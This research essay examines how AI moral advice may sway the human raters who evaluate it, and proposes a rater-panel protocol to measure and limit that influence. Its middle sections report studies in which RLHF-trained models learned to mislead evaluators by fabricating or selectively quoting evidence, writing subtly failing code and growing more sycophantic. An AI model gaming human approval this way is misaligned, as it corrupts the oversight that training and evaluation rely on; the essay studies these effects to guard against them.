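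Many studies, including the moral Turing test by Garcia and colleagues, ask people to rate AI moral advice after reading it. For example, in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used 20 dilemmas that readers had sent to *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* advice column. They compared answers from its columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, with answers from GPT-4, prompted with one of his replies as a guide to style.

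The raters in the 2023 pilot study were members of the public, MBA students and an expert panel of academics and clergy. None knew who had written which answer. Some rated single answers from 1 (not useful at all) to 7 (extremely useful), and gave the two sources similar ratings. Others read both answers and chose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's answer 57% of the time overall, with the public choosing it 59.6% of the time and the experts 55.5%. But only 11 experts made this comparison, so the true figure for experts could plausibly be between a third and three-quarters.

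The main study had 642 participants from the general public, whom the researchers randomly divided into three groups.

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | Whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI | 27.4% |
| The dilemma and both answers, with the sources named | Which answer was more useful | 46.8% |
| The dilemma and both answers, without the sources | Which answer was more useful | 53.7% |

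Meincke and colleagues conclude that people become less averse to AI advice once they see how good it is. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, goes further and reports that initially resistant participants "became more accepting". The study can't show that, because the researchers asked each participant only once, so the 27.4% and the 46.8% come from different people.

The two groups were randomly assigned, but they were also asked different questions, which makes their results harder to compare. Someone might prefer to consult a human about her marriage and still find the AI's answer more useful after reading both. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change in wording may explain part of the difference. Naming the source lowered preference for the AI's answers by about 7 points. This effect is clearer because the second and third groups read the same answers and chose between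 them in the same way.

Everyone who rated the advice's usefulness had just read it, and the researchers report no record of what raters thought the letter writer should do, either before or after reading. The ratings can therefore show which advice readers found more useful, but not whether it changed their minds or whether they would have called it useful if they had already committed to a different answer.

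Showing raters both answers probably protects the evaluation somewhat from the answers' influence on them. If GPT-4 and Appiah recommend different things, the rater sees a case for each. If they recommend the same thing, her choice can't depend on which verdict she prefers. Neither advantage applies when raters score a single answer from 1 to 7, and an average of about 5 could reflect ratings from many people whom the answer had just persuaded.

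The comparison still rewards persuasive writing. Meincke and colleagues note that participants judged the advice and its delivery together, and they call for research that separates the two. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it had found through its broad training. If he is right about persuasiveness, the ratings partly measure the system's influence on the raters.

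### What happens when the ratings train the system

The damage can go beyond a misleading score if developers use the ratings to train the system, as they do in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the original model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

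Suppose the system writes two answers with the same verdict, which half of the raters would accept without reading either answer. The first persuades 10% of the other raters, so 55% agree with it, while the second persuades 30%, so 65% agree. The reward model learns to score the second answer higher, and training makes the system write more answers like it. The next panel then reads more persuasive answers and gives higher ratings, even if the system's moral views never change. Developers can use those ratings in another round of training.

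This would be good if the second answer persuaded more people because its reasons were better. But the ratings don't show why it persuaded them, so training rewards misleading arguments as well as good ones.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used questions with known answers to test whether people judge a model's work less accurately after the model has been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, after reading the model's choice and its argument. In a programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The evaluators didn't know whether the work came from the model before or after training.

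| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' work more often, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the reading task, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained models made up evidence or quoted it selectively, and wrote programs that failed in ways people rarely test for.

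These were small models that are now outdated, and the evaluators had little time. In the programming task, the researchers also rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human judgment. But nobody had tried to make the models misleading, and Wen and colleagues detected the problem only because they had an answer key. Without one, as with moral dilemmas, evaluators would see the approval rate rise and would probably conclude that the training had worked.

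*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern. RLHF raised the share of a model's answers that received the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test set about marketplaces, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse mathematically when training makes a model more sycophantic. To a first approximation, this happens when answers that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than answers that don't. Raters who slightly prefer agreement can create this gap, which training then amplifies. The same reasoning seems to apply to persuasiveness. If answers that persuade raters earn higher average rewards, training should produce more of them.

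*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies an extreme version in which the reward is how much the listener's beliefs change. Training on this reward alone substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, because the reward didn't depend on whether the method of persuasion was acceptable. But combining guidance about strategy, a stronger starting model and a reward that also depended on the method improved both conduct and persuasiveness. When raters haven't made up their minds in advance, developers who use a panel's agreement ratings also partly reward changes in belief, though not deliberately.

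Developers' routine checks may miss bad ratings. In a study reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, so asking raters to explain a choice may not reveal that the recorded choice is wrong.

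Wu then trained reward models on data in which some preferences had been reversed at random. Reversing 10% of the preferences lowered the usual accuracy measure by only 0.9 percentage points. When half were reversed, using the reward model to choose among several answers worked no better than choosing at random. Yet the scores it gave its choices kept rising as the number of answers increased. Reversals did the most damage in close comparisons, where raters are also likely to be easiest to sway. However, these errors were artificial, and ratings that all shift toward one system's answers may have different effects.

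### Evidence from people who review content for a living

The risk of drift among working raters also depends on whether repeated exposure changes their own views. A limited search found no study that measured raters' moral views before and after a real evaluation. Experiments on ordinary users suggest that exposure might change views, but there is only weak evidence that a persuasive chat still has an effect even two weeks later.

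The closest evidence is about facts instead of morals and comes from content moderators, who review posts for technology companies. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) worked with a moderation company whose participating employees were mostly from India and the Philippines. The illusory truth effect is the tendency of people to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before. Before the study, the press had reported on moderators who came to believe conspiracy theories they were supposed to remove.

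During their workday, 199 moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After another task, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, and the effect was about the same for true and false headlines. The difference is small, but it came from one earlier exposure, and Lin and colleagues cite evidence that the effect grows with repetition. The result also shows that people who review content professionally are still susceptible to the effect.

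In a second experiment with 239 moderators, some judged how accurate the headlines were, rather than how interesting, when they first saw them. This removed the effect for false headlines. The result is encouraging for moral panels, because raters are already supposed to judge the answers critically. But a moderator can check a headline against what she knows about COVID-19, while a rater judging a moral verdict may have only the system's argument and her own unsettled view. Much also depends on what evaluators ask. Asking how useful an answer is, as the Wharton study did, may be closer to asking whether a headline is interesting than to asking whether it is true.

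## How can a panel prevent or measure the influence?

Evaluators can ask people for a verdict before showing them the system's answer, so that the answer can't influence the verdict. Researchers often study advice this way. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual three stages: a person makes a first judgment, reads the advice, and then makes a final judgment.

Suppose 10 of 20 raters say it is right to push the man off the footbridge. All 20 then read a system's recommendation to push him, and 14 now agree with it. Evaluators can use the first verdicts to report the system's agreement rate as 50%, and treat the 20-point increase as a rough measure of its influence. If they had asked the raters only after they read the recommendation, they would have reported 70%.

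### Judging before reading the answer

Giving a verdict before seeing the AI's advice might also make raters harder to sway. The evidence is mixed, and nearly all of it comes from tasks with right answers.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the most carbohydrate-rich ingredient. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to choose first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think.

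When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answer immediately picked the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who faced a forcing step. But people who faced a forcing step still chose correctly only 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. The three forcing steps didn't differ significantly from one another. Across all the pictures, including those where the AI was right, they made no significant difference to accuracy.

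A newer experiment used a task closer to moral advice. In Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers at a Chinese university chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. Yan compared their choices with the pair that an expert panel considered most defensible. Half of the AI recommendations contained a deliberate error. The table shows the final answers of the 148 trainees in the two groups that saw AI advice.

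| Final answer | Judged first | Read the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the experts after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Matched the experts after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first clearly helped teachers who then read misleading advice. They did about as well as a third group that had no AI. The small difference after good advice wasn't significant.

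*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found much less protection. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged defendants from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the evidence. Of the people who hadn't yet seen that assessment, 66% judged the case correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. After the first group saw it, only 43% of them gave a correct final verdict, which wasn't significantly better than the 34% in the group that had seen it from the start. Only 10 of the 74 people in the first group adopted the AI's verdict, while 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, apparently as a compromise.

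The results may differ because the researchers asked for the final answer in different ways. The teachers in Yan's study answered the original questions again, whereas Agudo and colleagues asked people to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, which made that assessment the default. A panel should therefore probably repeat the original question rather than ask raters whether they accept the system's answer.

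In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates before seeing an AI's. The researchers then measured what fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the AI's each expert moved, which averaged 0.51. Experts moved toward the AI's estimate whether it was better or worse than their own, and time pressure seemed to strengthen the effect. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing steps did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

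In moral experiments, many people have changed a verdict they had already given. About a third of participants in Tamura and colleagues' study reversed their judgment. Some of the cadets advised by a robot in Tossell and colleagues' study did too, and the cadets' median answer moved from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale. None of these studies had a comparison group that read the advice without judging first, so we can't tell whether giving a verdict first reduced the advice's influence.

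Tamura and colleagues found that people were more likely to reverse a judgment if they had been unsure of it or had found it difficult. General trust in AI and experience with chatbots didn't predict reversals. Asking raters how confident they are in each initial judgment may therefore be a better way to identify judgments vulnerable to influence than asking what they think of AI.

Raters should give all their first verdicts before they read any of the system's answers. If they alternate between judging and reading, the answers to early dilemmas could influence their first verdicts on later ones, as happened in the experiment with sad and happy faces. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants did every item alone and then did the same items again with AI support, in random order.

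The drawback is that raters have to read every dilemma twice. They may also rush the first verdict, which would make it a poor baseline because any further thought might change it. Asking them for a sentence or two about the main considerations would slow them down and give evaluators notes to use later.

### When first verdicts make raters stubborn

A rater who has committed to a verdict may defend it against a good argument. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of this among 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI tool that was more accurate than they were. Eleven saw the tool's assessment together with the X-ray, and the other eight made a provisional diagnosis first.

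When the tool flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its assessment from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. But those who judged first hardly used the tool, changing their minds only 5% of the time when it disagreed with their provisional diagnosis. They also found it less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Judging first didn't take longer, since both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each image.

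If moral raters react the same way, they will give a system low marks for disagreeing with them. The score would no longer reward persuasiveness, but a system would get little credit for noticing something the raters missed. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes a similar trade-off in earlier work on forcing steps, which made people follow less of the AI's correct advice as well as its incorrect advice.

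It is unclear how serious this is. Fogliato and colleagues studied only a few radiologists, who were experts and may have had good reason to trust themselves. Yan found no significant loss after good advice, but the experiment couldn't rule out a moderate one. The confidence interval included odds of a correct answer up to 40% lower among those who judged first.

Evaluators could let some time pass between the first verdict and the system's answer, so that raters feel less need to defend what they have just written. They could also tell raters that changing their minds isn't a mistake. These are reasonable guesses, but none of the experiments described here tested either one. Stricter steps have a further drawback. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) points out that too much disruption can frustrate people, increase their mental load and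 make them perform worse.

### Writing the criteria before reading the answers

Raters need a standard to judge how well a system reasons, because first verdicts can't show this. They can write the standard down before the system can influence it.

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compares three ways of dividing the work between people and machines:

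- The AI proposes a judgment and a person corrects it. This is quick, but the person sees the machine's answer first and may simply approve it.
- People judge everything without help. This avoids anchoring, but giving a single score to a long answer is hard, and tired raters become inconsistent and miss details.
- People decide what a good answer must contain, and the AI only checks which answers contain it.

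Dietz recommends the third arrangement and describes a prototype of it. Each criterion, called a nugget, is a single piece of information that an answer must include, should include or should avoid. A person highlights a passage or writes a note, a language model turns it into a precise question, and the person can edit the wording. The model then looks for matching statements in every system's answers and quotes them as evidence. It isn't allowed to add its own criteria.

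A panel can write its criteria before reading any answers, so that a fluent answer doesn't make evaluators forget a relevant fact. If a woman is deciding whether to move her father into a care home, and her brother would lose his home as a result, the panel might write that an answer must mention the brother. If a patient has asked for secrecy, the criteria might say that an answer should not claim he didn't.

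Dietz designed the tool for judging factual answers to search queries, and the paper reports no experiment with users, so we don't know whether it reduces anchoring. Two of its features would also need changing for a moral panel. First, people using the prototype read system answers while they write the criteria, because most of us find it hard to list everything that matters from memory. Dietz suggests hiding the systems' names and showing the answers in random order, but a persuasive answer can still influence which criteria people write. Second, people compare the final ranking with their impression of the systems and can adjust the weights. Because they have already read the answers, this check could bring the influence back.

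The notes raters write with their first verdicts are a safer starting point. If 20 people each write down what matters in a dilemma, someone will probably think of the brother. But this takes longer than a simple rating, and matching answers to the notes can show only whether an answer mentions a consideration, not whether it weighs it correctly. The choice of criteria also matters a great deal, as the rescoring of *MoReBench* showed.

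### Showing arguments for both sides

A panel can also give raters a good opposing argument alongside the system's own. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises forcing steps because the machine still explains only its own decision. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) explores an alternative called "evaluative AI", in which the machine gives evidence for and against each option without recommending one.

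A panel has to see a recommendation to judge it. But evaluators could pair each answer with one that defends the opposite verdict, written by a person or by the same system, and show each answer first to half of the raters. They could also have other people rate the texts in advance, as Ikeda did, to check that the two sides are about equally persuasive.

Showing raters a text for each side doubles the reading, and it fails if one text is much better than the other. On easy cases, it would also make a bad verdict seem more reasonable than it is. The method is attractive because it doesn't depend on warnings or disclosure, which have mostly failed to reduce influence. In the Wharton study of *The Ethicist*, raters saw two answers together, but the study didn't test whether the second answer reduced the influence of the first. An experiment still needs to compare showing raters one side with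 showing them both on moral questions.

### Private votes, rotation and spacing

Raters can influence one another, and the system can influence them too. If a panel discusses its cases, raters should submit written votes beforehand, which takes almost no effort. The Moscow study by Venerina and colleagues suggests that private voting protects people from group pressure but does little to protect them from the system's influence.

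Discussion can also ruin a comparison group. A rater who has read the system's argument may repeat it to one who hasn't, which exposes the second rater too. Evaluators should therefore keep the two groups apart until they have collected every judgment.

To limit drift, evaluators can cap how many answers a rater reads from one system, mix several systems in random order, and leave weeks between sessions. These steps are sensible because the AI's effect grew with exposure in the faces experiment, but a limited search found no experiment that tested whether rotation or spacing protects moral raters. Spacing won't help if the influence outlasts the gap. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, people's ratings were still shifted two weeks after the chats, so a two-week gap may well be too short, although regression to the mean could explain part of that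 result.

Rotation also means recruiting and training more people. If raters leave after one evaluation, the panel can't find out whether their views changed later, so some should stay on to answer reference cases.

### Comparing exposed and unexposed raters

A panel probably won't prevent all of the influence, so it also needs to measure how much remains. The most direct way is to compare raters who have read the system's answers with similar people who haven't. Schroeder and colleagues did this for tagging, and kept the groups separate by letting each annotator take part in only one condition.

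The second experiment by Lyu and colleagues shows how an unexposed control group helps measure influence on moral judgments. Compared with that group, people who talked to a chatbot that argued from consequences were more inclined toward utilitarian judgments, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. People who talked to a chatbot that argued from moral rules were less inclined toward them, by three-quarters of a standard deviation. The consequence-based chatbot didn't significantly reduce people's inclination to follow moral rules. Comparing only the two chatbots wouldn't have revealed this, or that both of them shifted utilitarian judgments.

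Evaluators who can't recruit a separate group can randomly assign opposite answers, as Krügel and colleagues did. For each dilemma, half of the raters read the system's answer and half read an equally polished answer for the other side. The gap between the two halves' verdicts measures the influence. Each rater can read the system's real answers on some dilemmas and opposing ones on others, so her general moral outlook affects both sides of the comparison equally.

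Only ratings of the system's real answers should count toward its score. The evaluators should tell raters afterwards that some answers came from elsewhere. The gap also depends on how persuasive the opposing answers are, so it doesn't measure the system's influence alone.

### Planting flaws in arguments

The first two methods measure all influence, including the effect of good arguments. Evaluators can test whether raters accept bad arguments by planting errors that people of any moral outlook would recognise. The objection about persuasion does not rule out this standard.

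Making a good planted flaw takes work. Yan edited drafts from GPT-4 so that each misleading recommendation contained one central error but sounded professional. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed her tasks. The error was to infer from her silence that she wasn't engaged. Seven experts rated the texts and gave the misleading advice 4.36 out of 5 for how wrong it was and 4.31 for how plausible it looked. Eight students explained in interviews how they understood the scenarios, and 48 people took part in a pilot.

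Yan also made two versions of the task, so that each scenario came with good advice for some teachers and flawed advice for others. With only one version, a high error rate might just mean that the scenarios with flawed advice were harder.

A moral panel could copy most of this procedure but should choose simpler errors. Yan's experts had to agree on the best way to teach. A panel of ethicists might not agree on the best verdict, but they would probably agree that an answer is wrong if it misstates the facts of the scenario. A rater who discovers a planted error may become suspicious of the real answers and mark them down, so evaluators should plant only a few errors and put most of them near the end.

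### Reference cases and drift

Examiners may become stricter or more lenient over weeks of marking, which is a problem similar to drift. Examination boards that mark on screen often mix in scripts that senior examiners have already marked. If an examiner's marks on these scripts differ too much from the agreed marks, a supervisor steps in.

A panel can repeat reference cases in the same way, but it has no agreed marks to compare the answers with. If raters' answers change, the cause could be the system, a news story or practice. Dietz notes that annotators refine their standards as they work, even without help from an AI. Evaluators therefore have to compare the change among raters exposed to the system with the change among unexposed raters.

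Suppose that both groups answer the same reference cases in January and June, with these approval rates:

| Group | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed raters | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Unexposed raters | 41% | 44% | +3 points |

The estimated drift is 15 − 3 = 12 points. Comparing only the June figures would give 11 points, and looking only at the exposed raters would give 15. The subtraction works if the two groups would have changed equally without the system, which random assignment makes much more likely. Ideally the unexposed raters would also do some rating, for example of answers written by people who take different sides. Otherwise the 12 points could include the effect of months of practice at rating.

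Raters may remember their earlier answers and repeat them to look consistent, which would hide drift. Evaluators can reduce this by changing the names and details in each case, provided they have checked that other people answer the new version similarly. Raters also must not see the system's answers to the reference cases, or the cases will measure their memory of those answers.

### How many raters it takes

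Small panels can easily produce a difference of 12 points by chance. To detect a difference between two approval rates, p₁ and p₂, on a single yes-or-no question, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 45% and 55%, the result is 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 people per group.

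Asking each rater about several cases reduces this number, but not in proportion, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each rater answers m cases and her answers have a correlation of r, the number of raters falls to (1 + (m − 1)r) / m of the original. Tamura and colleagues give a useful value for r. Each of their 130 participants judged two dilemmas, and the correlation for whether a person reversed her judgment was 0.227. They calculated that the 260 observations were worth about 212 independent ones. With the same correlation, a panel would need these numbers:

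| Reference cases per rater | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 390 |
| 2 | 239 |
| 5 | 149 |
| 10 | 119 |
| 20 | 104 |

Even with an unlimited number of cases, the panel would still need about 89 raters. Measuring each rater's change from her own first answers reduces the requirement further if people's answers are stable. If the correlation between a rater's January and June answers to the same case is 0.7, the requirement in the last row falls from 104 raters to about 62. At that correlation, a panel with only 10 exposed and 10 unexposed raters could reliably detect a drift of about 25 points or more, so the 12 points in the example would be inconclusive. Several panels would have to pool their reference cases to detect a drift that small.

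Measuring immediate influence takes far fewer people. If 20 raters each judge 40 dilemmas, and see the system's answer on a random half and an opposing answer on the rest, the panel collects 400 judgments for each kind of answer. That is enough to detect a gap of about 10 percentage points, though the gap would have to be slightly larger if some raters are much easier to sway than others. So a panel of ordinary size can find out whether a system is swaying its raters today, but usually not whether it has changed their moral views over six months.

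### Do AI judges avoid the problem?

Evaluators increasingly use language models as judges. An AI judge doesn't get tired, and if each judgment starts in a new conversation, earlier answers can't influence it. But the judge's instructions can still anchor its judgments.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight models in 192,000 attempted evaluations. The models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, a note in the instructions presented the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had picked that score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about the text. The table compares the results with and without the note.

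| Model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Scores fell reliably for seven of the eight models, all except Llama-3.1-8B. The effect was tiny for some models and didn't depend on model size in any simple way.

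The researchers also had GPT-4.1 check labels for 441 marketing messages that people had already classified. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of an earlier classifier's mistakes without seeing the old label and 11.3% with the note that included it. When GPT-4.1 would have labelled a message correctly on its own, a note with a wrong label made it switch to that label 10.2% of the time.

The note contained more than the earlier score, so the score may not be the only cause. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's score fell by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model may have treated the note as a sign that the text had failed before, rather than anchoring on the number. On a summary, however, lower earlier scores led to lower new ones.

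Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the note removed the average loss of accuracy on the marketing messages but didn't help on the summary, where the score fell by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63 points. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave earlier scores out. This is much easier with a machine than with a person, who can't choose to forget an answer they have already read.

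None of the texts posed a moral dilemma, and newer models may react differently. But AI judges have other problems as moral raters. In Kohli's experiment, nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Dietz warns that a judge similar to the system under evaluation may reward answers for sounding like its own. In a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, cited by Kapetanovic and colleagues, rewording moral decisions shifted language models' answers by 45% and people's by 5%. An AI judge still has to read the system's argument, which may persuade it too.

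### A protocol for about 20 raters

The following steps combine the methods for a panel that judges 40 contested dilemmas. Each step ends with the kind of evidence behind it.

1. Recruit about 40 people from the same pool and randomly choose 20 as the panel. The others never see the system's answers. *Tested on moral judgments, as a way to measure influence.*
2. Have both groups answer 20 reference cases that the system's answers will never discuss. *Untested as a check on drift in moral raters.*
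3. Ask the panel for a verdict on all 40 dilemmas before anyone reads an answer, with a confidence rating and a note of the main considerations. Don't let raters change these verdicts later. *Tested on other tasks. Moral experiments have used first verdicts, but without testing whether they reduce influence.*
4. Turn the raters' notes into a list of what each answer must include, should include and should avoid. *Untested.*
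5. Wait at least a few days. Then, for each dilemma, show a random half of the panel the system's answer and the other half an equally polished answer for the opposite verdict, without naming the source. *Random assignment of opposite answers is tested on moral judgments. The delay is untested.*
6. Repeat the original question, and then ask for a rating of the reasoning. Don't ask whether the rater confirms the answer. *The order is tested on other tasks. The wording is untested.*
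7. Add four or five extra answers with planted factual errors, mostly near the end, and leave them out of the score. *Tested on other tasks.*
8. Collect every judgment privately before any discussion. *Tested on moral judgments, for pressure from a group but not for influence from the system.*
9. Calculate the system's agreement rate from the first verdicts in step 3. Next to it, report the gap between raters who read opposite answers and the share of planted errors that raters missed. *Untested as a complete scoring method.*
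10. Repeat the reference cases with both groups after the last session and a few months later, and combine the results with those of other panels. *Untested.*
11. Give the next evaluation of the same system mostly to new raters, but keep asking the old ones about the reference cases. *Untested.*

An evaluator with less money could drop the comparison group and the reference cases and still measure immediate influence. Step 3 is the most valuable for its cost, because the first verdicts remain uninfluenced even if every later step fails. The protocol assumes that raters read fixed answers. If raters chat with the system instead, evaluators can't prepare an opposing answer to each reply. *AI Watchdog* also notes that its authors knew of no test of whether forcing steps protect against manipulation in longer conversations.

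The protocol can't produce an uninfluenced rating of reasoning, because raters have to read an argument to judge it. Criteria written in advance limit how much their standards can shift, but someone still has to decide whether the answer weighs the brother's home sensibly against the father's safety. Evaluators can publish the measured influence next to the reasoning score, but they shouldn't simply subtract it, because some of the raters who changed their minds may have learned something.
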